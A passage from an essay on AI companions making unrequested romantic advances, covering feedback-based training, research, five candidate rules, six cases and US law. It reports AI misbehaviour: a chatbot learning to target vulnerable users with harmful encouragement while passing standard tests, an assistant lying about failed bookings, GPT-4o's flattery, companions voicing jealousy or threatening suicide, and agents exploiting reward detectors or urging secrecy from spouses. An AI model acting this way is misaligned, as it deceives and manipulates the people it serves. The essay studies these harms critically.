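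This avoids some of the problems with hearts, because an annotator has to choose between two replies and can't leave. But annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the stated goal was still to increase engagement. In week-long tests, seven of the eight models released to the public beat the model they were compared with, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how deeply people engaged. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% to 5.8%. That should help a user who has set up a character as a friend, if the instructions rule out romance.

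Return visits are also hard to interpret because people may come back to a chatbot even when they would rather talk to a person. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 Americans who used general assistants for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal talk, often without noticing. Many had doubts about relying on a chatbot but kept using it because therapy cost too much or they didn't want to burden their friends. One would still be counted as a returning user despite wishing they had a person to talk to instead.

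Vecchione and colleagues blame the drift on systems built to deepen engagement. Their interviews are good evidence about why people stay, but users can't see how a company trained its model, so the interviews can't show that training caused the drift.

### Learning whom to target

An agent can also score higher by learning which users reward which behaviour and treating them differently, a danger that an average score can hide.

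Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot was a safety-trained Llama model. After several rounds of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it encouraged the gameable users to give in and still gave the others sound advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable.

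The chatbot could tell these users apart because their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on it. The result also held with less obvious cues. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found nothing wrong with the model trained on the 2%, since it behaved well with nearly everyone.

This suggests that a companion agent could learn to declare love only to users whose messages sound lonely. Sometimes that would be harmless personalisation. If the agent reliably found the 100 users in the invented example who welcome an advance, nobody else would be bothered. But a heart rating doesn't show whether a user wants a romance or is merely easy to draw into one.

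All the users were simulated, and a language model decided how they voted. The experiment shows that a model trained on user feedback can learn to identify a small group of vulnerable users if one exists, but it doesn't show how many real users vote that way.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later studied real user ratings in *Who's in Charge?*. They used software to search more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting users' beliefs, making moral judgments for them or taking over their personal decisions. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs-up more often than average.

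Users gave a thumbs-up much less often than average when they had acted on the assistant's words, for example by sending a partner a message it had written, and the transcript suggested they regretted it. But users who had come to believe something false still rated the assistant above average. People can lower their ratings when they notice a harm, but many harms go unnoticed.

These ratings come from people who chose to vote, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering answers, choosing the replies it scored highest did not make those answers much more or less common, so the model neither reproduced nor corrected the bias in the raw votes.

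### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A change of this kind reached ChatGPT's users in an update to the GPT-4o model, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, though each change had looked beneficial by itself. The ratings were therefore probably one cause among several.

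The checks before release failed in a similar way because they relied on users' approval, which OpenAI had also used in training the model. The small group of users who tried the new model liked it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. The company had no release test for flattery, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the process.

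OpenAI afterwards promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when its metrics look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week, a point that applies equally to affection.

The episode was about agreement, and OpenAI did not report any rise in romantic advances. An agent that only agrees with people waits for the user to escalate the relationship. But the same votes could reward an agent for escalating first if enough voters liked it.

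### Liking an agent and being better off

A defender of user ratings might argue that people know what they like, and that an agent they like is probably doing them good. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this over four weeks.

Researchers adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the high end, it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, told users more about itself over time and showed an interest in them. At the low end, it was formal and cold. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

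At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

People who talked to the warm versions became more attached over the month. They were sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew with time. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet the warm versions had no detectable effect on their emotional health, loneliness or social contact. Their mood improved slightly just after a chat, but this effect also faded.

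These results show a problem with rewarding first impressions. Developers usually collect ratings after a single exchange, when warmth has its largest advantage, so they would overestimate how much people will like warmth a month later. The ratings also wouldn't measure attachment or health.

But the experiment doesn't show that warmth harmed people. The average effect on health was close to zero, though four weeks may be too short for a slow benefit or harm to appear. People liked a moderately relationship-seeking model best and reacted against the most intense one. A reward based on how much the average user likes an agent would therefore push it towards moderate warmth but no further, which gives some protection against declarations of love on the first evening.

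The averages hide differences between people. About 23% of participants came to want the agent more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern.

The warm versions combined several behaviours, so we can't separate the effects of taking the initiative from those of friendliness in general. The experiment also didn't include romance as a separate condition.

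### Other reasons an agent might go first

Like feedback, romance in an agent's training text can make it forward. Irvine and colleagues had fine-tuned Chai's chatbot on novels because ordinary conversations had made it bland.

Persona prompts can have a similar effect, so a creator can make a character flirt by describing it as flirtatious, without using a reward model. Kirk and colleagues compared their method with written instructions to be more or less relationship-seeking. They found that instructions alone changed the behaviour of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and changed Claude's considerably more. When simulated users asked these models mid-conversation to change their manner, the models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

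Companies also make deliberate choices, such as Replika's blurred pictures. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six apps respond when users say goodbye, and one never pressured users to stay. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such manipulation is a design choice. That seems right, but choosing what to train on is also a design choice, so we can't tell from comparing finished apps whether the prompt, the interface or the reward caused the difference.

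*Affective AI Safety* (2026) names training that rewards engagement, agreement and satisfaction as a common structural cause of emotional harm from chatbots. Han and colleagues have shown that a reward can make an agent more affectionate, but nobody has published the same test for unrequested advances, so it is still unproven that such training causes them.

These explanations can also work together, because feedback amplifies what a model already does. Suppose a model trained on novels makes an advance in 1% of its replies, and a reward model always scores advances above other replies. If the model writes four replies and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps an advance is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If training then makes the model write advances at that rate, a second round raises the rate to about 15% and a third to about 47%. Real training is slower, because developers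 limit how far a model can move in each round and other rewards counteract the change.

A developer could separate the causes by training several versions of one model that differ only in the reward, giving them all the same persona prompt, and counting how often each escalates the relationship beyond the user's level. Han and colleagues' three versions would have suited this test well.

### Changing what the training rewards

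The simplest remedy is to count objections. A complaint button helps, but most refusals are in the chat, where users write "stop" or change the subject. Software can look for these, though it will make some mistakes. In the invented example, finding 18 objections among the 900 unhappy users was enough to reverse the score, so even a poor detector might help.

Exits are harder to count, and treating every one as a failure repeats Chai's mistake with "Sleep well". A developer should compare how often people leave after an advance with how often similar users leave after an ordinary reply, and give more weight to deleting the app than to ending a chat. This accounts for some of the missing users but doesn't show why they left.

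Williams and colleagues' work shows a weakness in counting objections. An agent can reduce complaints by making fewer advances, or by making them only to people who never complain. In the second case, shy and dependent users might receive more advances.

Labelling who initiated an escalation deals with this more directly. Before counting a heart, software could check whether the reply was an unrequested escalation, and ignore the heart if it was. In the example, this would remove the 10 hearts, and the ordinary replies would win by 1 to 0 even if no user complained. Replika's blog post describes software that already sorted messages from both sides into categories, one of which was "romantic". A company with such labels has much of what it needs to see who brought romance into a chat.

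This discards real information, since those 10 people did like the advance, but the company can learn what they want by offering a setting, without surprising the other 990. Accuracy is the greater difficulty, because Moore and colleagues' raters often disagreed about whether a message was romantic, and the software would also need a record of permissions given long before the current chat.

Delayed measures of wellbeing would catch harms that no single reply reveals. After a month, a company could ask users whether they were glad of how the relationship had developed, how lonely they felt and how often they saw friends. It couldn't easily use these answers to score individual replies, because a user may have had a thousand of them by then. Han and colleagues likewise warn that long-term signals such as retention are difficult to model. The measures are better suited to choosing between whole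 versions of an agent, as in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. The company would have to include people who left, or it would survey only those satisfied enough to stay. It also shouldn't rely on satisfaction alone, since Sharma and colleagues found users who rated the assistant highly after coming to believe something false.

A separate penalty for unrequested escalation would act during training. Suppose the total reward is:

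helpfulness + w × (chance of a heart) − k × (unrequested escalation)

The last term is 1 if the reply escalates unasked and 0 if it doesn't. The developer chooses the weights w and k. In the example, the chance of a heart is 0.010 for the advance and 0.001 for an ordinary reply. If the two are equally helpful, any k above 0.009 × w removes the advantage. If the detector catches only half of all advances at random, k has to be twice as large.

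But a detector's mistakes are systematic, and training will teach the agent to exploit them. If the detector recognises "I love you" but misses "I've never felt this way about a user", training will favour the second, and no value of k will prevent that. Williams and colleagues saw something like this in a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings. When they filtered the lies out of its training, it began talking users out of making the booking.

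A large enough reward can also outweigh a penalty that is simply added to the total. Meta's chatbot had a separate safety reward throughout, but its violations still rose slightly once hearts counted. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for their "bye" problem: hearts would count only for replies that were already helpful enough. A developer could apply the same rule to escalation, so that hearts could not make up for an uninvited advance.

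A penalty that is too broad could make agents cold, which also hurts people. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse for it, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The penalty should therefore apply only when the agent goes beyond the user's level of warmth, so that it can still respond warmly to a warm user.

Whatever reward a company chooses, it should test the finished agent with a different detector from the one used in training, and have people read some of the long conversations. They should separately review how the agent treats users who seem lonely or dependent, because an agent that misbehaves with 2% of people will look fine on average. If they find advances that the scores did not reflect, the company should hold back the release, even if users who tried the agent loved it.

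## Five rules for when an agent may go first

Before a company tests its agent for unwanted advances, it has to decide which advances it would accept. The five main candidate rules for the agent are to never escalate first, to match the user's level, to ask before any change of level, to act only with standing permission, and to act whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Most real policies mix several.

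### Never escalate first

Under this rule, an agent can return affection but can't offer it first. Moore and colleagues are stricter, recommending that general-purpose chatbots show no romantic or platonic interest in users. They count messages that stress a friendship or partnership as platonic interest, such as a chatbot telling a participant it was "proud to have walked this with you". A chatbot that followed their advice could not write this even to a user who had just called it a friend.

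The best argument for never going first is that the agent doesn't have to guess what anyone wants. If it is too reserved, the user can say something warmer and get a warmer answer. Moore and colleagues add that, in the logs they read, romance and belief in the chatbot's sentience seemed to come before other delusions, such as imaginary scientific discoveries. But we can't tell from these logs how often attachment leads to delusion. The researchers answer the objection that such talk is harmless in fiction with the case of one participant, who began by generating fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. That is a good reason to watch long stories carefully, but one case is weak support for restricting fiction for everybody.

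OpenAI's policy for adults is close to the basic rule. According to *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by OpenAI staff, the company wants ChatGPT's default personality to be warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds". The post also rules out giving the assistant romantic interests or a fear of death. ChatGPT can still respond warmly to a warm user under this policy.

OpenAI's policy for teenagers is much closer to the stricter version. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also shouldn't call itself a friend, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. These limits apply no matter who starts, so if a 15-year-old writes "I love you", the chatbot should not say it back.

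Character.AI went further. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, it first gave teenagers a separate model built to prevent romantic or suggestive exchanges, and stopped them from editing the chatbot's replies to get around the limits. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25, while still letting them make videos and stories with its characters (Fortune, 2025). Ending the chats prevents any escalation in them, but it also prevents harmless conversations.

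Even the milder versions can go wrong if they make an agent suspicious of ordinary warmth. When Anthropic gave Claude a memory in 2025, it added instructions to keep a "professional emotional distance" and to watch for signs of dependence, including remarks like "talking to you helps". In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this would damage many ordinary conversations, and that Anthropic could instead run a separate program to look for unhealthy ones. One reader worried about people with no other relationships, who might have used a relationship with Claude as a first step towards others. The reader thought that therapists should keep such a distance, but doubted that language models could do it well.

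Mowshowitz was giving a judgment, not reporting a test, and he acknowledged that people inside the company know more than he does. He also objects to a ban on warmth, which is different from a ban on going first. If a user writes "talking to you helps" and the agent replies "I'm glad", the user has made the first move and the agent has only matched it.

### Match the user's level

Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions match the user's level of intimacy. They take the idea from social penetration theory, so a companion that followed it would also become less intimate when the user did. Several companions in their study didn't do this. When a student mentioned that he was tired of studying and asked how his companion was, it responded to this everyday remark by seeking reassurance, saying it now wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

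Matching is attractive because users set the pace just by talking, without having to find a menu, and affectionate users get an affectionate agent. But matching offers no protection when a user takes the relationship in a harmful direction, so it needs an upper limit.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has contained such a limit since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a section called "Respect real-world ties" discourages language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user sees it as a companion. The section has the document's highest level of authority, so nobody can override it in a conversation. A start-up that builds a romantic companion on one of these models is therefore supposed to follow this section too.

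It is hard to tell how well this works. In the figures OpenAI published with the change, the share of acceptable answers on an automated test of emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97%, but experts who judged the answers found only 42% fewer undesirable ones. Mowshowitz reviewed these figures and concluded that the automated test needed to be harder.

Chen and Hiniker also advise that companions not end every turn with a question, because loving partners leave each other some room. OpenAI made a similar change in March 2026, when it updated a model to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". These teasers resemble the tactic that kept people in the chat longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, which was hinting at one more thing to say.

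### Ask before any change of level

Namvarpour and colleagues' standard of affirmative consent leads to a rule that the agent should ask before escalating the relationship. The strongest argument for asking is that the consent is specific and recent. Someone who set the agent to be a romantic partner in January may feel differently in June after meeting somebody, and asking then would reveal a change that the old setting wouldn't show.

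But a question about intimacy can itself be an escalation, as with "Shall we be partners?" One solution is for the app to ask instead of the character. Chen and Hiniker describe how the dating app Bumble responded to a British law that requires platforms to protect people from unsolicited nude images. Its software detects and blurs nudity in the pictures users send, and the recipient can then view, block or report each picture. The question comes from the app, so the recipient doesn't have to answer the sender.

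A companion app could put the same kind of screen in front of its own sexual content. But Replika's blurred selfies looked much like such a screen, and they were advances and sales pitches. A screen protects people only if refusing once stops it from appearing again, and if the company earns nothing when they accept. Even then, it would be better not to generate the picture until someone asks for it.

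### Act only with standing permission

Tang and colleagues defend the strictest form of this rule, under which friendly behaviour never counts as permission. Its main advantage is that the user decides before the agent can try to persuade them. It also leaves a record, so an auditor who finds an agent's declaration of love can check whether the user had turned romance on, without having to interpret months of hints.

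OpenAI adopted a looser form in September 2025 for agents that can take actions, such as making bookings. The Model Spec compares the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, who may act only with the client's "explicit or implicit agreement" on actions and costs. Under the spec, the assistant should also prefer reversible steps. These principles are sensible for bookings, but if a company applied them to relationships, an agent could treat months of friendly conversation as "implicit" agreement to a romance.

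Permission has to cover what the agent writes as well as whether it may write. When one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study visited her boyfriend, her AI companion sent notifications asking why she was with "a person and not me right now". Even if she had agreed to notifications, she presumably hadn't agreed to messages expressing jealousy.

The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would give parents some of this control. They could set time limits, change privacy settings, and disable rewards and push notifications (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). The right to disable notifications helps only if a parent uses it, so it is weaker than a rule of standing permission, which would leave notifications off until somebody turned them on.

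### Weigh the benefit against the harm

Horvitz's rule is the most flexible of the five because it has the agent weigh the consequences of each move. The agent can then treat a birthday greeting and a marriage proposal differently without separate instructions for each. Under the other four rules, whether the agent may make a move doesn't depend on how much the move would affect someone's life.

Among the large companies, Anthropic's approach is the closest to this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) generally favors good judgment over fixed rules. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and says that when users come for emotional support, Claude should show that it cares about their having other support as well. It also holds Claude to a standard of honesty that excludes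 even white lies, so an agent speaking for itself couldn't write "I've been missing you all day", however comforting that would be.

One of their reasons for preferring judgment applies to all the stricter rules. They believe training a model on even a narrow rule can change its behaviour broadly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't help the person, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping the person. Similarly, an agent trained never to go first might stop asking how a user's job interview went. They describe this as their current understanding, so it is a risk to test for rather than an established effect.

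The legal idea of a duty of care involves similar weighing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that chatbot companies should have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for it and publish the results. American courts sometimes judge what is reasonable with a formula from a 1947 case. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. Suppose keeping romance off by default would cost a company $1 million a year and remove a 10% yearly chance of a $20 million harm. The expected harm is $2 million a year, so the company should keep romance off by default.

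This adds the user's losses to the company's calculation, which might otherwise omit them. But a court usually makes that calculation after somebody has been hurt, and putting a dollar value on a teenager's attachment is no easier for a judge than for an engineer.

### Six cases

Six hypothetical cases make the rules easier to compare. A 15-year-old's homework helper says "I love you". A companion set to "friend" flirts with an adult who has never flirted with it. A companion that someone chose as a romantic partner proposes marriage. An agent suggests that a user hide their chats from their spouse. Another suggests that a user with empty evenings try a local choir. A sixth agent writes to a man who hasn't opened the app in the two weeks since he told it about his wife's funeral.

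The table shows whether each rule would let the agent make the move.

| The agent's move | Never first | Match | Ask first | Standing permission | Weigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework helper says "I love you" | No | No | Only after asking | No | Probably not |
| "Friend" companion flirts | No | No | Only after asking | No | Perhaps |
| Chosen partner proposes marriage | No | No | Yes | If the choice covered it | Probably |
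| Agent suggests hiding the chats | No | No | Yes | Only if permitted | No |
| Agent suggests a choir | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if permitted | Yes |
| Agent writes to the widower | No | Unclear | Only after asking | If he chose check-ins | Unclear |

None of the five rules gets every case right. All of them would at least delay the homework helper's declaration, but two fail if the pupil says "I love you" first. An agent that only has to avoid going first may then say it back, and so may one that matches the user, because neither rule depends on whether the user is old enough for the conversation. The rule of asking also lets the helper raise the subject with a child, as long as it phrases it as a question. OpenAI's limits for teenagers avoid both mistakes because they don't depend on who starts.

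With the flirting friend, weighing is the least reliable rule. The user is warm and talks to the agent every night, so the agent may estimate a high chance that they would welcome more. But the user chose "friend" when they could have chosen "partner", which is much better evidence of what they want than the agent's estimate. Asking permission to flirt fails because it is itself a form of flirting.

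The two most cautious rules can be too strict for a marriage proposal. A proposal in an app has no legal effect, and some users who choose a romantic partner would love to get one as a surprise. An agent that had to wait for the user to bring up marriage could never surprise them. A rule that the agent must ask first would still allow this, because a proposal is already a question.

Still, a proposal matters. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion took her to an imaginary playground, told her she was the most important person in its life and more or less proposed. When she later wanted to break up with a companion that had become possessive, it threatened to kill itself. The proposal may have had nothing to do with that, but an agent that can ask for a lifelong commitment should also make it easy to end one, as Chen and Hiniker recommend. A "romantic partner" option that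 mentions the character may propose, along with a way to leave that the character can't contest, would handle this case well.

The rule of asking fails completely on hiding the chats, because even a polite "Shall we keep this between us?" does the harm. The two most cautious rules stop the agent from suggesting secrecy, but they don't stop it from agreeing that secrecy is wise if the user first says that their wife doesn't know about the chats. Weighing gives the right answer only if the agent counts the benefit to the user, which is zero, and ignores the benefit to the company. A user can reasonably permit a story about a secret affair, but that permission shouldn't extend to advice to deceive their real spouse.

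OpenAI's principles for teenagers are the closest thing to a policy on secrecy. Under them, the assistant must refuse to help conceal harm, and OpenAI lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the subjects that need extra care. Both seem to be aimed at secrets that the teenager asks the assistant to keep. If an agent shouldn't help a teenager hide a danger, it plainly shouldn't suggest hiding it.

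The choir example is a problem only for the rule requiring standing permission. Under that rule, a user who never opened the settings would never hear about the choir, although the suggestion takes two seconds to ignore. The rule should require permission only for moves that deepen the relationship with the agent or reach the user outside the chat. A suggestion about other people, made during a conversation, would then not need permission.

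The widower is the hardest case. Matching gives no answer because he has been silent, so there is no level to match. The agent can't ask permission to write without writing to him. If it never goes first, it withholds a message that he might be very glad to get. If it weighs the consequences, the possible benefit and the possible harm are both large, and it has almost no information about whether he is alone in the flat or surrounded by family.

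Permission is the best rule for this case, but the agent still has to use judgment. He may have turned on check-ins a year ago because he liked getting a joke on Friday afternoons. That permission still stands, but the agent clearly shouldn't send the joke. It could send one short message that doesn't ask for an answer, then wait.

### Different rules for different moves

Each rule fails somewhere, so it is sensible to use different rules for different escalations. One way to sort the escalations is to ask when a fixed rule is needed. Askell and colleagues think fixed rules make most sense when mistakes are severe, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

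Secrecy for the agent's sake, invitations to meet the agent, and romance with children all meet the three conditions. A mistake can be disastrous, the agent knows little about the user's life, and a user or a company may try to persuade it to make an exception. A ban would also prevent no good use, except in stories that an adult has chosen. These moves should be banned outright, whether the agent or the user goes first.

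Adult romance, sexual content and messages outside the chat are different because many people want them. A ban would deny them to those people, but an agent that guesses who wants them could impose them on someone who doesn't. Standing permission avoids both problems because the agent initiates them only with people who have agreed in advance.

Everyday warmth doesn't need formal rules. An agent that matches the user's warmth and occasionally asks about something they have already mentioned will rarely do much harm. The agent can weigh benefits and harms when deciding whether to suggest joining a choir, or what to write within a permission the user has given, but it shouldn't decide whether it needs that permission in the same way.

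A mixed system creates disputes over borderline cases. Somebody has to decide whether "You looked lovely in that photo" is friendly warmth, which the agent may match, or flirting, which requires a setting. A company that wanted more romance could stretch "friend" to include both. A single strict rule would leave less room for this, but it would also block the marriage proposal or the message to the widower for people who had asked for them. And a wrong guess usually does the least damage in borderline cases.

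### What the law requires

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots before most other states. New York's law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, requires companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine, and to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human.

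SB 243 has extra rules for users the company knows are minors. The app must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. The company must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Neither law would do much in the six cases. SB 243's limits on sexual material don't stop a homework helper from saying "I love you" to a 15-year-old, because the phrase isn't sexually explicit. Neither law expressly forbids an agent from flirting with an adult who chose it as a friend, suggesting that the user hide the chats, or writing first. They regulate what the company discloses, how it handles a crisis and, in California, what minors see. They let the company decide who escalates.

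New York's law mentions initiative in its definition of an AI companion, which includes a system that asks unprompted questions about emotions, remembers earlier conversations and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Because all three conditions must be met, a company might argue that an agent which declares love without being asked, but never asks an unprompted emotional question, isn't an AI companion. California's definition is harder to avoid this way because it depends more on a chatbot's capabilities, such as sustaining a relationship over many conversations.

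A law's definitions also determine which products it covers. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have been trying to word state laws to exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general assistants would leave out the products most people use.

Older consumer law may cover some advances. Chen and Hiniker point to Match Group, whose dating service sent people notifications about supposed admirers to sell subscriptions. Match is now under a permanent Federal Trade Commission order restricting deceptive advertising. A companion that tells a user it misses them next to an offer to subscribe is doing something similar. Its developer could reply that its customers know the admirer is software, which Match's customers did not. At the state level, Moore and colleagues note that 42 attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in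 December 2025 to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies.

No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The CHATBOT Act would rely on parents. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, was much stricter as first written. It would have banned AI companions for minors and required companies to check users' ages.

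### The case against bans, and the replies

Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes bans of this kind. She agrees that children's suicides and other recent events show a need for regulation, but argues that legislators are copying policies that failed for social media, such as age checks and bans. She says these cut children off from the benefits without addressing the risks. She also objects to limits on content, to compulsory time limits and to blaming sycophancy. There were nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, and she expects a patchwork of laws that is hard to comply with and protects nobody very well.

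She is right that a ban on chatbots for all minors would be poorly targeted. A gay teenager with hostile parents would lose a place to talk, and a pupil might lose help with algebra, even though a company could directly forbid the behaviour the ban is meant to prevent. A rule that an agent may not start or reciprocate a romance with a child still allows other conversation. It is closer to the "targeted safeguards" she asks for than to the bans she criticises.

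Her objection to age checks is also serious, because the checks either require personal information or rely on guesses. OpenAI automatically puts anyone its system estimates to be under 18 into the teenage version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a system classifies 95% of both minors and adults correctly, and that 100,000 of a million users are minors. It would catch 95,000 minors and miss 5,000. It would also put 45,000 adults into the teenage version, where they would make up nearly a third of the users. Those adults would reasonably want a way out that doesn't involve sending in a passport.

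Ambrose's alternative is a flag that parents can set when they give a child a phone. Apps with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag and block that material if it is set. The app would learn only the child's age group, and adults would not have to prove anything. This would work well for pornography but would do less about escalation, because "You're the most important person in my life" would probably not count as age-restricted material under any ordinary definition. It would also do nothing for children whose parents never set the flag.

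One way to combine the two positions is to make the cautious behaviour the default for everyone. If an agent never starts a romance until an adult turns that setting on, the company needs to check ages only when somebody asks for it. The 45,000 adults would keep an ordinary assistant, and most would never face an age check. Those who wanted romance would still give up some privacy by showing their age, but fewer people would have to.

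Ambrose would also rely heavily on parents, since they want different things for their children and can adjust controls accordingly. This argument is reasonable for screen time but weaker for secrecy, because parents can't supervise chats they don't know about. Banning agents from encouraging children to hide their chats would therefore support her approach.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, disputes companies' occasional claim that their own policies make laws unnecessary. It argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of those they made to the White House in 2023. A company's commitments may also not extend to others that use its technology. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy a year after announcing the end of open-ended chats for minors, and Disney has opened the bidding for a licence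 to its technology at $20 million. Another company that licensed the technology would not automatically inherit the ban. Meta withdrew its permission for romantic roleplay with children only after a reporter asked about it, which suggests that someone outside the company needs to read private guidelines.

A published policy is better, but the chatbot may not follow it. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", saying it didn't reliably send teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. This failure is different from romantic escalation, so it is little evidence of how well OpenAI's limits on romance work. But it shows why Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to publish test results as well as intentions.

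The same group observes that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. That is a reason not to rely on the larger companies to restrain themselves voluntarily. Ambrose could also use the point, since a teenager shut out of a careful product may find a careless one. A law that applied to every product would reduce the difference in safeguards, though it would be hard to enforce against a small app run from abroad.

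For adults, the main worry is losing freedom. Millions of people enjoy AI companions, and officials who find AI romance distasteful might use safety as an excuse to end it. Travis Butterworth, who lost his Replika "wife" when the company changed its limits, had harmed nobody. Moore and colleagues advise that general chatbots should show no romantic or platonic interest. If that became law, it would prevent adults from having tender conversations they had asked for.

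A rule about initiative interferes much less, because it restricts what the company's product does unasked and leaves the user free to ask for anything legal. Someone who wants a forward lover can choose one. The drawbacks are small: the user has to find the setting and may feel embarrassed by it, and the company then holds a record of a private taste. The law could limit what companies do with that record and require the setting to be easy to find, so that a company worried about lawsuits doesn't hide it.

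Lawmakers would have more trouble with enforcement. Moore and colleagues warn that their software produces too many false alarms to judge individual conversations. A fine for each unrequested advance would lead to arguments about what the user had hinted. Companies would probably respond by making their agents cold, which is what Mowshowitz feared.

Laws can more easily govern what a regulator can check without interpreting a conversation, such as whether romance is off by default, whether one tap stops all notifications, and whether a refusal lasts until the user changes it. A regulator could also require a company to run a standard test before each release and publish how often its agent escalated first. Such a law would not have to settle whether one ambiguous compliment went too far, and companies could still choose how to train their agents.
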